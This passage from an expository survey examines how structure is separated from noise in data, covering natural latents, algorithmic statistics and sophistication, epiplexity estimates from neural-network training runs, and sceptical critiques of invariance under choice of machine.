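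A source that Janzing and Schölkopf describe for another purpose shows when the construction succeeds. A random string c assigns one of two biased coins to each position, and the source tosses each position's coin one or more times. Suppose c has 1,000 bits, and one coin gives a 1 in 10 per cent of tosses and the other in 90 per cent. With one toss per position, an output leaves about 470 bits of c unknown. With nine tosses, it leaves about five on average, which is less than the logarithmic error term. So c is a good latent only for long outputs. In general, different programs must produce distinguishable outputs, and each output must be long enough to identify the program that produced it.

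The string and probabilistic theories also give different results for the coins. If c is a fixed part of the distribution, two outputs are independent samples, so the Shannon mutual information between them is zero. As strings, however, they share almost all the information in c, unless the observers already know c.

Other pairs of strings share a lot of information but have no natural latent. Shen gives the example of a random point and a random line through it, in a plane where each coordinate takes 2^n possible values. The point has two coordinates and the line has a slope and an intercept, so each takes 2n bits. Once the point is known, the line needs only a slope, so the pair takes 3n bits and the two strings share n bits. But no string with n bits of information is nearly computable from both the point and the line.

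If such a string existed for typical pairs, its 2^n possible values would sort the points and lines into blocks, each with about 2^n points and 2^n lines. These blocks could account for all 2^(3n) pairs of a point and a line through it only if nearly every point in a block lay on nearly every line in the block. That is impossible, because two different points have only one line in common.

Shen gives a stronger result: for every string s, K(s) ≤ 2K(s|a) + 2K(s|b), up to a logarithmic term, where a is the point and b is the line. This sets a lower bound on any latent's errors. Take n = 1,000. A latent with a redundancy error of r bits has a complexity of at most about 4r bits. A latent with a mediation error of m bits needs a complexity of at least about 1,000 − m bits to account for the information that the point and the line share. Hence m + 4r is at least about 1,000, so at least one of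 the two errors is about 200 bits or more.

The complexities alone don't determine whether this failure occurs. Two 2,000-bit pieces of a random string that overlap by 1,000 bits have the same individual and joint complexities as the point and the line, but their overlap is a natural latent. Romashchenko and Zimand (2017), in *An operational characterization of mutual information in algorithmic information theory*, prove that the mutual information of any two strings is, up to a logarithmic term, the length of the longest secret key that two people, each holding one string, can agree on by communicating in public. For example, someone who knows the line can announce its slope, and someone who knows the point can then work out the intercept, which gives them n shared bits that an eavesdropper doesn't know. Without communication, the shared information may be impossible to extract, but a natural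 latent requires it to be available in each string separately.

It is unknown how often the real world is more like the overlapping pieces than like the point and the line. A reviewer of an earlier post by Wentworth and Lorell says that which environments and agents lead to many natural latents is an open question. The reviewer of the bar post raises a different doubt, that people's categories also depend on what they care about. Neither condition accounts for preferences, but a drinker with an allergy may need a distinction that saves very few bits.

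### What the observers still have to share

The customer and the bartender use the same universal machine. Wentworth and Lorell note that the two can use different machines if we add the length of a program that simulates one machine on the other to the errors ε and ε′. If that program is 10,000 bits long, the theorem guarantees nothing about a 1,000-bit recipe.

The observers also need the same background knowledge and the same division of the bar into individual glasses, which Wentworth and Lorell call their "most egregious simplification". But their probabilities no longer need to match. The probabilistic theorem requires an exact match, as the million-bit channel example showed. In the string version, both observers see that channel's actual input and output. If the two strings match, the message is the natural latent for both, and if they are unrelated, the latent is empty for both.

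### Concepts as recoverable parts of experience

In the bar example, the division into glasses is given. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, starts from a single string I that contains all of an agent's experience and asks which ways of dividing it are natural. Hu wants a definition that allows concepts to change, as "planet" did when astronomers reclassified Pluto.

Hu's basic notion is a "determination", a collection of strings in which a short program can recover any one from the others. It is modeled on the parity bit, an extra bit that records whether the number of ones in a message is odd, which lets a reader work out any one missing bit from the rest. Dividing I into parts P_1 and P_2 is a determination if a short program can recover I from the two parts, and either part from I and the other part. For example, an agent might divide a video I into everything that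 belongs to the cat, P_1, and everything else, P_2. Requiring recovery in every direction ties each concept to the experience it came from.

Hu measures how natural a division is by its "excess information",

Δ = K(P_1) + K(P_2) − K(I).

This is the number of bits wasted by describing the parts separately. It equals the information the parts share plus any information in them that isn't in I, up to a logarithmic term. Separating the two glasses of vodka has an excess of 1,000 bits, because both descriptions include the recipe. Separating the vodkas from an unrelated drink has almost no excess. A low excess corresponds to the requirement in the bar that different groups share no information. But Hu's definition doesn't identify what the members of one group have in common, as a natural latent does.

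Excess also sets a minimum on the number of bits one agent needs to convey a concept to another. The sender gives a hint for each part, which Hu calls a "ground", or seed. The receiver, who has the same experience I, looks for the division whose parts are easiest to describe given their seeds. For example, someone can point to the cat in the first frame of a video, and the receiver can follow it through the rest. Hu proves that the seeds for the two parts must together contain at least as many bits as the excess of the division they select. This is because the receiver could always put all of I in one part and leave the other empty, which takes at most K(I) bits to describe. Given the seeds, the selected division must take no more bits than that, so the seeds must supply whatever its parts require beyond K(I).

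The theorem doesn't imply that a division with low excess is a useful concept. Putting everything in one part gives an excess near zero, and so does cutting a random string at any point. Hu acknowledges the case of the empty part and requires each concept to come with a method that actually compresses its share of the experience. Concepts then compete for each contested piece, which goes to the one that can describe it in fewer bits. For text, Hu suggests measuring those bits with a language model by adding up log 1/p over the words or word fragments, where p is the probability the model gives to each. When each concept has its own trainable copy of the model, however, one copy can win nearly everything. Hu regards this collapse as useful and proposes merging the winner into the base model and starting again. But the collapse shows that competition doesn't reliably prevent the trivial division.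 The final boundaries also depend on which compressors the agents use and how much computation they have available. Hu therefore proposes a public server with a fixed machine and a fixed library, so that nobody can make a concept look simple by hiding information in private software.

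## The bounded-observer view: structure depends on computing power

The definitions built on K let a program run for any finite time. Real observers have limited time, so they may be unable to find a string's minimal sufficient statistic even if they accept it as the right abstraction. And if only an unlimited observer could use that abstraction, it may not be the right one for anyone else.

### What a searcher can find out

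To find a model of at most a bits for a string x, a searcher can run all programs of up to a bits in parallel. Whenever a program halts after printing a finite set that contains x, the searcher keeps that set if it is smaller than the best one so far. The logarithm of the kept set's size never increases and eventually reaches h_x(a), the value of the structure function, so the search approximates the function from above. If the searcher instead keeps the set that gives the shortest two-part code, the code's length also never increases and eventually reaches λ_x(a).

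Vereshchagin and Vitányi note that a search for the shortest code never returns to a model it has discarded, so the searcher holds the final model after finitely many changes. No general method can detect when this has happened, because some programs are always still running and one of them may yet print a better set.

The third curve, β_x(a), gives the smallest randomness deficiency within the budget. For a fixed set S, the estimate of K(x|S) falls as the search finds shorter programs, so the estimated deficiency, log |S| − K(x|S), rises. The search also keeps finding new sets, any of which may have a lower deficiency than all the earlier ones, so the estimate of the minimum can go up or down at any time. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that, for strings of length n, no procedure whose estimates only rise can always end within n/3 bits of the true value, and no procedure whose estimates only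 fall can always end within n/(log n)^4 bits. Someone who knew K(x) could approximate the curve from above, up to the logarithmic error term, by subtracting K(x) from the estimate of λ_x(a).

This is a further reason to search for short codes rather than directly for a good fit. A searcher who always picks the set with the lowest estimated deficiency has no upper limit on the true deficiency, and may return to a set already rejected. A short code limits the true deficiency, as described earlier. If the searcher switches models only when the new code is shorter by a large enough multiple of log n bits, every switch improves the fit, provided that the old model's description was the shortest possible.

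Finding the minimal sufficient statistic is hard even when K(x) is known. Suppose a searcher has a 3,000-bit model that gives a two-part code of 50,000 bits in total. If a 45,000-bit code turns up later, the model was not sufficient. If a 500-bit model turns up with the same 50,000-bit total, the first model was not minimal. A searcher who knew K(x) could tell whether the model was sufficient, but not whether it was minimal. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that no algorithm given x and K(x) can reliably find the complexity of the minimal sufficient statistic, even to within n/(10 log n) bits, or about 5,000 bits for a million-bit string. Andrei Muchnik showed that an algorithm given that complexity as well can approximate the whole curve of code lengths.

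Chaitin proved that every formal system has a constant above which it cannot prove that any particular string's complexity lies. A string with a lot of structure must be complex, so the same limit applies to proofs of high sophistication. Finzi and colleagues put the constant at no more than a few thousand bits for typical machines, and compare it with the terabytes of information in the largest AI models.

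### Intricate objects with short programs

Even if someone could find the minimal sufficient statistic, it might not divide structure from noise in the way they hoped. Suppose a pseudorandom generator with a 2,000-bit program stretches a 256-bit key into a million bits. The output has a complexity of at most about 2,300 bits, so its structure and noise together can total no more than that, but to anyone without the key it looks like a million bits of noise.

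The same applies to a simulated fluid that starts in a simple state. However chaotic the flow becomes, a short program can reproduce every eddy, so an observer with unlimited computing power finds little structure or noise in it.

Real randomness adds noise but hardly any structure. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, consider any short program that tosses coins as it runs. Their model is the set of all outputs about as probable as the one that occurred. Describing this set takes only the program and about log n bits for the approximate probability, and the actual output is almost certainly a typical member. Sophistication therefore stays low for any physical system with a simple start and simple probabilistic laws, however intricate it looks.

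Kolmogorov saw part of the problem in 1965, when he wrote that his measure ignored how hard it is to get from the program to the object. He proposed K^t(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Semenov and colleagues show how far K^t(x) can differ from K(x). For any computable time limit t(n), let x be the alphabetically first string of length n that no program shorter than n bits prints within t(n) steps. Its time-limited complexity is at least n. But a program with no time limit can find x by running every program shorter than n bits for t(n) steps, and it needs only about log n bits to specify n. Kolmogorov promised to study the time-limited measure elsewhere but never published more on it.

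### Coffee and cream

Aaronson and colleagues wanted to measure how complicated a cup of coffee looks as cream mixes into it. The cup is simple while the cream lies on top and again once the mixture is uniform, but it seems complicated in between. They suggested that limits on computing time might make sophistication useful for such systems. But they knew of no efficient way to approximate the time-limited version, so they used a cruder substitute.

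The "coffee automaton" is a square grid of cells that starts with ones for cream in the top half and zeros for coffee in the bottom half. In the interacting model, each step swaps one pair of neighbouring cells with different contents, so a cell never holds more than one particle. In the non-interacting model, any number of cream particles can share a cell, and every particle moves one cell in a random direction at each step.

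To measure complexity, Aaronson and colleagues replaced each cell with the average over a small square around it and rounded the averages to three levels: mostly coffee, mixed and mostly cream. They then compressed this blurred picture with gzip and used the compressed size as a proxy for the complexity of a model, the set of all states with the same blurred picture. They used the compressed size of the original grid to estimate entropy.

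The string doesn't determine how much blurring to apply, or what kind. Aaronson and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that particles interact only with their neighbours and that people see large features more easily than small ones. This is reasonable for coffee, but it assumes an observer with limited eyesight rather than limited computing time.

In both models the entropy estimate rose towards a plateau, while the complexity estimate rose and then fell. The peak complexity grew in proportion to the grid's side length, and the time to reach it grew in proportion to the number of cells.

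The rise in the non-interacting model was suspicious, because a proof rules out high complexity there. Each particle moves independently, so the expected amount of cream in a cell depends only on its row and the time. Averages over large enough squares almost certainly stay close to the expected values. The grid size and the number of steps are therefore enough to calculate the blurred picture, apart from small rounding differences, and those two numbers take only a logarithmic number of bits to write down.

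The rounding had created the extra complexity. The averages change smoothly between the cream and the coffee, so some row always lies close to the boundary between two levels. Tiny fluctuations push some of its cells to one level and some to the other, and gzip needs more bits to encode the resulting speckle. Aaronson and colleagues increased the number of levels to seven and reset each cell that was within one level of its row's most common value to that value. The peak nearly disappeared from the non-interacting model but remained in the interacting one. They took this as evidence that interaction makes the mixture complex, and asked for a proof.

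However, complexity provably does not become large in the original automaton. Aaronson thanks Brent Werness for this news in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, and proposes a different model in which the tip of a tendril of cream wanders at random through the coffee and leaves a trail. Given the proof, the peak that survived the correction was probably another measurement artefact or an effect of small grids. The paper had warned that compression gives only an upper bound on complexity. A compressed file may be large because the compressor missed a shorter description.

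### A two-part code with a time limit

Finzi and colleagues put the limit on computing time into the definition itself. Their models are probabilistic programs. For strings of length n and a time limit T, a program P is allowed as a model only if, within T(n) steps, it can calculate the probability P(x) of a given string x and can also use random bits to produce a sample from the same distribution.

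Let X be a random variable whose values are strings of length n. The best model P* is the program that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over X. If several programs tie, the shortest one wins. The two parts of this code are

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log 1/P*(X)].

S_T, the epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), measures structure, and H_T, the time-bounded entropy, measures noise. Their sum never increases as the time limit grows. It is at least the Shannon entropy of X, and at most n bits plus a constant because the uniform distribution is always available as a model.

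Pseudorandom data counts as noise because a model must be able to calculate probabilities. Someone with the generator's program can produce sample outputs quickly by choosing keys at random. But to calculate the probability of a given string, they would have to count how many of the 2^256 keys produce it, and trying them all would take far too long, so the generator is not an allowed model of its own output. Replacing K with K^t in the older definition of sophistication would not make pseudorandom data count as noise, because a short program that contains both the generator and the key prints the output quickly.

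Finzi and colleagues prove this for every secure generator G that stretches k random bits, written U_k, into n bits. For an observer limited to polynomial time, meaning a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the input length,

n − 2 − nε(k) < H_Poly(G(U_k)) ≤ n + c

and

S_Poly(G(U_k)) ≤ c + nε(k).

Here c is a constant, and ε(k) is the advantage an efficient test can have in distinguishing the generator's output from coin tosses. For a secure generator, ε(k) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of k. If n is a million and ε is one in a billion, the terms with ε add up to a thousandth of a bit. All but about two of the million bits then count as noise, although the Shannon entropy is only 256 bits.

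The bound on noise holds because no model can encode n coin tosses in fewer than n bits on average. If an efficient model encoded the generator's outputs in noticeably fewer bits, the code length would serve as a test that distinguishes them from coin tosses. The bound on structure then follows by subtraction, because the total is at most n bits plus a constant and the noise takes up nearly all of it.

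The theorem applies to a random variable, the generator's output for an unknown random key. It fails for a single output with a fixed key, because a model can then contain the key, run the generator and assign a probability of one to the resulting string. The table compares four sources of million-bit strings, again with 2,000 bits for the generator's program.

| Source | Total code, unlimited time | Structure, S_T | Noise, H_T |
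|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | about 1,000,000 | small constant | about 1,000,000 |
| 0101... or 1010..., equally likely | small constant | small constant | about 1 |
| Generator, random key | about 2,300 | small constant | about 1,000,000 |
| Generator, fixed key | about 2,300 | about 2,300 | almost none |

The last two rows have the same time limit and may describe the same file; only the ensemble differs. The ensemble hardly matters for an unlimited observer in this case, because the total is about 2,300 bits either way, but it determines whether a limited observer finds a million bits of noise or almost none. Epiplexity therefore combines Kolmogorov's two-part code with Shannon's ensemble. In machine learning applications, X is usually a whole data set, treated as one draw from all the data sets the same source could have produced. Larger data sets usually have higher epiplexity, because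 more samples make finer patterns worth describing.

A second theorem concerns whether any data have high epiplexity at all. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. There is then a sequence of random variables X_n, one for each length n, with

S_Poly(X_n) = Ω(log n),

which means that the epiplexity is at least some fixed multiple of log n for large n. This is a small guarantee, of the same order as the error term in algorithmic statistics. The proof counts possibilities and doesn't identify an example. Finzi and colleagues call this a very modest amount of structure, far below the growth seen in some natural data. Algorithmic statistics has the opposite problem: it guarantees strings in which nearly every bit is structure, but they are too peculiar to expect in nature. The case for high epiplexity in real data therefore rests on measurement.

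### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues restrict the models to neural networks. Counting the bits needed to store a network's weights would give far too high a figure, because a huge network trained on a little data may have learned almost nothing. They instead describe the training run that produced the weights, since a receiver who can repeat the run obtains the trained network.

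The simpler of their two methods is *prequential coding*. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first token, a symbol or word fragment, using the probabilities that the network currently gives. Both sides then train their networks on that token and move on to the next. The bits sent add up to the network's losses along the way, and they convey both the training data and the final network. To isolate the network's share, one subtracts the number of bits that the final network would need to encode the same data:

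|P| ≈ Σ [log 1/P_i(Z_i) − log 1/P_M(Z_i)],

where Z_i is the training token at step i, P_i is the network just before it trains on that token, and P_M is the final network.

This sum is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls steadily from 8 bits per token to 3 over the first ten million tokens and then stays flat, the region is a triangle with an area of 25 million bits. With coin tosses the loss never falls, and with a simple repeating pattern it falls almost at once, so the area is small in both cases.

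This estimate may be too large or too small because it is the difference between two code lengths, each of which may be longer than necessary. The subtraction also relies on the chain rule, which need not hold under a time limit.

*Requential coding* avoids these problems with a second network. At each step a teacher network generates a synthetic token and a student network trains on it. The receiver has an identical copy of the student, so the sender only has to encode the difference between what the teacher produces and what the student predicts. The code length per token is roughly the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions. Adding up these lengths gives the size of an explicit description of the trained student, with a known running time. The method typically takes two to ten times as long as prequential coding. The prequential estimates are usually several times larger,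 but the two methods rank similar data sets in much the same order.

With either method, Finzi and colleagues adjust the network's size and length of training to get the shortest total code within the budget. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and applying it to the data takes more. The budget has to cover both because the short program includes the training run, so a network that predicts well but takes too long to train is excluded.

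*Compositional Objectives* (2026) studies a third approach, which Zhang and Levin developed to train networks to increase an approximation of epiplexity. Their approximation uses the eigenvalues of a matrix (its spectrum) in place of a program length. The paper finds that when the sum of the eigenvalues is fixed, this score favours spreading them more evenly. Such a score may be useful in training, but it would need separate evidence that it tracks the length of the best model.

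### Cellular automata

The clearest experiments use elementary cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits can specify any of them.

Finzi and colleagues gave language-model networks a random row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row that results after 48 steps. Each data set contained 100 million tokens. Rule 15 produces simple periodic behaviour, and the network soon predicted it almost perfectly, so the estimates of both structure and noise were low. With rule 30, which is chaotic, the loss didn't improve at all, so estimated noise was at its maximum and estimated structure was near zero. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, and estimated noise was moderate while estimated structure was high. To an observer with unlimited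 computing power, the three cases are almost the same, because the first row and an eight-bit rule determine the last row exactly.

More computing power usually lets an observer find more structure, but a further experiment with rule 54 shows that it can also lead the observer to find less. One type of network predicted the final row directly. As the computing budget grew, its estimated epiplexity rose, probably because it learned more of the small patterns that travel along the row and what happens when they collide. Another type worked through the intermediate rows one at a time. Above a certain budget, this second type gave the shorter code, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply because the network had enough computing power to apply the rule itself and no longer needed a catalogue of patterns.

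By Kolmogorov's standard, the rule is a better abstraction of the data than the patterns. But the patterns are more useful to an observer who cannot carry out every step, even though describing them takes more bits. Finzi and colleagues expect sudden drops of this kind to be rare in natural data. A simulation based on the basic laws of physics might give a much shorter program for a photograph or a text, but no physical observer could run it.

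A network may also need structure that the process behind the data never used. In another experiment, the source applied four steps of rule 30 to 32 random cells, some of which were hidden from the network. With h cells hidden, there are 2^h possible starting rows. The computation needed for good predictions grew exponentially with h, as it would if the network had learned to try the possibilities and eliminate those that didn't fit. Over the range of h where this computation was feasible, the estimated epiplexity increased with h.

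In an easier version, the source generated sequences of 512 symbols from an eight-symbol alphabet, using a random table of the probabilities that one symbol follows another. The network received this table with none, some or all of its columns missing. With the full table, it only had to read the probabilities, and with no table, it only had to infer them from the sequence. Estimated epiplexity was highest when some columns were missing and the network had to do both. Generating the sequences required no inference. Epiplexity therefore measures the structure an observer needs to predict the data, which can exceed the structure of the source.

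### The order of the data

Shannon's entropy and Kolmogorov's complexity give the same total whether one describes X first and then Y, or Y first and then X, apart from the usual error term for K. Under a time limit this can fail. Let f be a one-way function that rearranges the strings of length n, let X be random and let Y = f(X). Anyone who has X can compute Y, but getting X from Y is infeasible. Finzi and colleagues prove that

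H_Poly(X|Y) + H_Poly(Y) > H_Poly(Y|X) + H_Poly(X) + ω(log n),

where H_Poly(Y|X) is the noise left in Y once X is known, and ω(log n) is a quantity that eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n. Starting with Y leaves extra apparent noise in X that an unlimited observer would not see.

As a practical example, Finzi and colleagues trained networks on a large collection of chess games from Lichess, written in two ways. One version gave the moves first and then the final position, which can be worked out simply by tracking the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the network had to infer which moves could have led to it. The two versions did not differ when computing power was low, but with more of it, the second had both more noise and more structure.

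They then trained the same networks further on two new tasks. The two did about equally well at finding the best move in chess puzzles, but the network that had seen the position first was clearly better at judging which side was ahead. This fits the idea that it had learned more about positions. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on a given task, because the structure may be irrelevant to it.

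The chess result is weaker evidence about time limits than it seems. Swapping the moves and the final position is a fast, reversible operation with a very short program. By a basic property of the definition, a model of one version can be turned into a model of the other with a few extra bits and a little extra time, so the shortest total code should be almost the same length for both. The gap therefore reflects the requirement that the networks predict each record from left to right. An observer with the same time limit who could read the record in either order might not find it.

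### Text and images

Finzi and colleagues compared three kinds of natural data (web text, chess games and small colour images) under a budget of 6 × 10^18 operations, with networks of up to 160 million parameters. Epiplexity was a tiny part of the total information in all three. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. The images had the most total information, but more than 99 per cent of it was noise, such as the exact values of individual pixels.

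Finzi and colleagues also estimated epiplexity at a much larger scale, a trillion tokens and 10^25 operations, using published formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Text again had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest. Converting the images into a coarser set of visual symbols raised their epiplexity considerably, probably because the network could then concentrate on larger features, so the ranking depends partly on how the images are encoded. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the difference between text and images helps explain why training on text improves performance on many other tasks, while training on images usually doesn't.

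Some further support comes from a method for choosing training data that favours sources on which the loss is falling fastest. In an earlier experiment led by Yiding Jiang, one of Finzi's co-authors, networks with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 125 billion tokens did better on several tests when this method selected the data. Finzi and colleagues found that the selected data also had higher estimated epiplexity. The agreement is encouraging but not very surprising, since the prequential estimate measures the area under the loss curve, which tends to be large for data on which the loss keeps falling.

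The experiments show that networks with the same budget learn very different amounts from different data. But their estimates of S_T have the same weakness as the compressed pictures of coffee, because a better network or training method might find a shorter code that divides structure from noise differently.

### What observers with the same budget share

On this view, structure depends on an observer's computing power but not on the observer's tastes or purposes. Once the random variable, the reference machine and the time limit are fixed, S_T and H_T are the same for everyone. Two cryptographers without the key should both regard the generator's output as noise. Someone with the key may disagree, and neither side need be wrong, because the key changes the ensemble.

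Two observers can agree on how much structure the data has without agreeing on the abstraction. Two programs of the same length could tie for the shortest code and still represent the data quite differently. For natural latents, a theorem lets one observer translate another's latent, whereas the definition of epiplexity only requires the two programs to be equally long.

Setting a time limit also requires choosing a machine whose steps are counted. Changing the reference machine changes K(x) by at most a constant, but it also changes running times, so a program that finishes within the limit on one machine may be too slow on another. Semenov and colleagues point out that there is no "right" computational model, and suggest that this may be one reason Kolmogorov dropped the subject.

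This difficulty largely does not affect the theorems about pseudorandom generators. Ordinary computers can simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown, so a task that takes polynomial time on one takes polynomial time on the others. But any actual observer has a specific budget, and the experiments use a fixed number of operations, so even a factor of two can matter. Near the threshold for rule 54, someone whose machine needs twice as many steps may need a long catalogue of travelling patterns, while a user of the faster machine needs little more than the eight-bit rule.

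The choice of machine becomes negligible if the time limits are larger than any computable function of the program's length. But limits that large lead back to Kolmogorov's structure function, and so to an observer with far more time than any real observer has.

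## The sceptical view: choices that each theory leaves open

The bounded-observer view requires someone to choose a machine and a time limit. The other theories also need settings that the object doesn't supply, and a sceptic can argue that these settings largely decide what counts as structure. Bloem and colleagues made this case against the algorithmic view in a 2015 paper. They described two fundamental problems with the published proposals and concluded that it "may be impossible to objectively quantify the sophistication" of data.

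Bloem and colleagues use "sophistication" for a family of measures that includes Kolmogorov's structure function, Koppel's measure and the "effective complexity" of the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd. The family also includes "facticity", which Adriaans, one of the three critics, proposed in 2012.

### Cutting the shortest program in two

In *The problem of Sophistication*, their notes to a talk on the paper, Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans use K(x) as the standard for a measure of structure, S(x). K(x) has no upper limit, and a change of reference machine alters it by at most a constant. They want S(x) to have both properties. They also want K(x) − S(x) to have no upper limit, since otherwise S(x) would amount to K(x). They care most about the machine's effect on S(x), and argue that if S(x) changes greatly with the machine, it is an arbitrary function of the data and not a property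 of it.

The most obvious proposal fails this test. It measures the amount of structure in x by the length of the first part of the shortest program for x. That part gives the number of a Turing machine, and the rest is the input to that machine. But a universal machine can use very long codes for the numbers of other machines. In one example, a machine V reads 2^i zeros followed by a one, then simulates machine number i on the rest of the input. Calling machine number 20 takes over a million zeros, and calling a machine that normally takes 400 bits to describe would take more storage than the observable universe has.

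If the reference machine V numbers other machines wastefully, K(x) barely increases, because a program for V can use a fixed number of extra bits to call an efficient universal machine and then describe everything in that machine's language. The first part of the program is then the same for every string, so its length carries no information about x. If we forbid universal machines in the first part, its length depends on how wastefully V numbers the remaining machines.

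### Why the invariance theorem doesn't fix the cut

The remedy is to measure a model by its own complexity, K(f), as the definitions in algorithmic statistics do. K(f) changes by at most a constant from one machine to another, but Bloem and colleagues point out that the amount of structure can still change by much more.

Let soph_s(x) be the complexity of the simplest model whose two-part code for x has at most K(x) + s bits, where s is the slack. Suppose translation between machines U and V costs at most c bits in either direction. Then K(x) and K(f) each change by at most c, so a model that qualifies on U with slack s also qualifies on V with slack s + 2c. Hence

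soph_{s+2c}(x) on V ≤ soph_s(x) on U + c.

This inequality limits the change in structure only if the slack may change too. With the slack held fixed, no limit follows.

Suppose K(x) is 50,000 bits and x has two candidate models. The first takes 3,000 bits and gives a total description length of 50,020 bits, while the second takes 40,000 and gives a total of 50,000. If a model's total may exceed K(x) by at most 15 bits, only the second qualifies, so x has 40,000 bits of structure. On a different reference machine that describes the first model in ten fewer bits but changes nothing else, that model's total falls to 50,010 bits. It now qualifies, and x has 2,990 bits of structure. A ten-bit change in the description language has therefore reclassified about 37,000 bits from structure to noise without changing K(x).

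K(x) is the minimum of many description lengths, so switching to another universal machine can't change it by more than it changes those lengths. But the description that attains the minimum, or comes close to it with the smallest model, can change completely. The split into structure and noise depends on which description we pick, so the invariance theorem, which only bounds the change in K(x), doesn't guarantee that the split stays the same.

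### A model that absorbs everything

A universal machine can itself serve as a model. Let p be the shortest program for x on the reference machine U. Take U as the model and p as the input that selects x. If describing U takes u bits, then

K(U) + |p| = u + K(x).

The total exceeds K(x) by the constant u. So if the slack is at least u, every string has sophistication at most u. A novel, a photograph and a record of coin tosses would all have the same model, "run the following program", and everything specific to each one would count as noise.

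Vitányi proves this and replies that models must be total functions, which halt on every input. U is not total, because some programs run forever. No total function can simulate all the others, because for any computable list of total functions f_1, f_2, ... on the whole numbers, the function g(i) = f_i(i) + 1 is also total and differs from every function on the list.

The restriction makes the measure nontrivial. Vitányi proves that for every length n some string has a sophistication of at least n − log n − 2 log log n, up to a constant. For a million-bit string, this bound is only about 30 bits below the full length, ignoring the constant. The amount of structure hardly differs between sets, distributions and total functions, and he argues that it collapses only when the class of models contains a universal member.

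Bloem and colleagues respond with a total function that is almost universal. It runs a program p for at most A(p) steps, where A is the Ackermann function, which eventually outgrows any fixed tower of exponentials. If p hasn't finished by then, the function returns a default output, so it halts on every input. Its description has a fixed length. It reproduces any string whose shortest program finishes within the limit, so it can serve as the model for all of them, just as U did. They show that on some reference machines it is always the model selected for ordinary strings. On those machines, only information that would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to unpack counts as structure.

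If the slack grows with log n, it eventually exceeds the length of the Ackermann model on any machine, but the choice of machine affects how long the string must be before this happens. For example, if the model takes 500 bits and the slack is ten times log n, the string must have 2^50 bits, or about 140 terabytes, before the model is sure to qualify.

A theorem from within algorithmic statistics supports the sceptics. Charles Bennett's "logical depth" is, in a simplified form, the least time in which a program no more than s bits longer than the shortest can print x. Sophistication is measured in bits, so Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, convert this time into the length of the shortest program that runs at least that long before halting. They prove that the converted depth and the sophistication agree, up to logarithmic terms in both the slack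 s and the value. A string that some near-shortest program prints reasonably fast, like the record of the simulated gas, therefore has almost no sophistication. Requiring totality ensures that sophistication does not vanish for all strings, but it still nearly vanishes for ordinary data.

Nikolay Vereshchagin proposed a stricter requirement, that a short total program must also compute the model from the data. Antunes and colleagues report that the resulting sophistication can be much larger than the usual one, and that strings with high values can occur with non-negligible probability in some experiments. This may be a better definition, but it makes the amount of structure depend on which programs must be total.

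### A machine on which every string is its own model

The opposite failure is overfitting. Algorithmic statistics excludes the set {x} only because some simpler model usually qualifies too. Bloem and colleagues prove that on some reference machines no simpler model qualifies, because every model except single-string sets incurs an arbitrarily large penalty.

One such machine uses a language that has a short command for printing a set with one member but requires 1,000 filler bits before the description of any larger set. The language is still universal, and its complexities differ from the usual ones by at most a constant. But with a slack below 1,000 bits, "all strings of length n" no longer qualifies as a model for a record of coin tosses, and every toss counts as structure. Bloem and colleagues conclude that sophistication equals K(x) either on every machine or on only some machines. Each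 outcome violates one of their conditions.

They say that underfitting affects all known versions of sophistication and overfitting affects almost all. They also claim, without proof, that no definition could succeed. They call their arguments for this informal and say they would be happy to be proved wrong. They still think the study of sophistication has been worthwhile for what it revealed about non-stochastic strings and depth.

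### How much a few bits of slack can change

The sceptics' machines are contrived, so a defender might propose fixing one sensible machine for everybody. The slack would still be open. Antunes and colleagues prove that for every large enough slack s there are infinitely many strings x with

soph_s(x) − soph_{s + e log s}(x) ≥ ¾ |x|,

where e is a fixed constant and |x| is the length of x. For a given s, the extra slack is a fixed number of bits however long the string is. A slightly larger increase replaces three quarters with any fraction below one. If the slack may grow by a multiple of log n, the sophistication can fall from nearly n bits to a multiple of log n.

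The proof adapts the method that Vereshchagin and Vitányi used to build strings with a prescribed structure function. In outline, it produces an n-bit string that a program can shorten by, say, 50 bits, although no model much simpler than the string itself gives any of that saving. If the slack is a little under 50 bits, only models nearly as complex as the string qualify, so almost the whole string counts as structure. Raising the slack to a little over 50 bits allows the model "all strings of length n" to qualify, and then none of the string counts as structure.

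On a plot of the structure function, this string's curve runs parallel to the sufficiency line, about 50 bits above it, and joins it only at the far end. For a string of a million bits, the gap would be too small to see. The instability comes from looking for the point where two almost coincident lines first meet.

This suggests that the best defence of the algorithmic view is to keep the curve and give up the single number. Antunes and colleagues conclude that the sophistication of a string is a function of the slack, much as Kolmogorov's original proposal was a function of the budget. The inequality given earlier shows that changing the machine shifts this function by at most 2c bits in slack and c bits in value. Antunes and colleagues prove a similar result for converted depth, restricted to machines that take at least one step per bit of x. Even the language with 1,000 filler bits shifts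 the curve by only about a thousand bits, which matters little for a string of a million bits.

The defence leaves a choice open, because an abstraction is one model and the curve gives a different model at every budget. An astronomer who wants the laws of gravity still has to decide how many wasted bits to tolerate.

### Two attempts at a stable number

Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow proposed adding the slack s to the score instead of fixing it. Their coarse sophistication is the smallest value of soph_s(x) + s over all s. In the two-model example, the larger model scores 40,000 and the smaller scores 3,000 plus 20 bits of waste, so the smaller is selected on both machines. By the earlier inequality, changing the machine alters the score by at most 3c bits, so this measure meets the invariance test.

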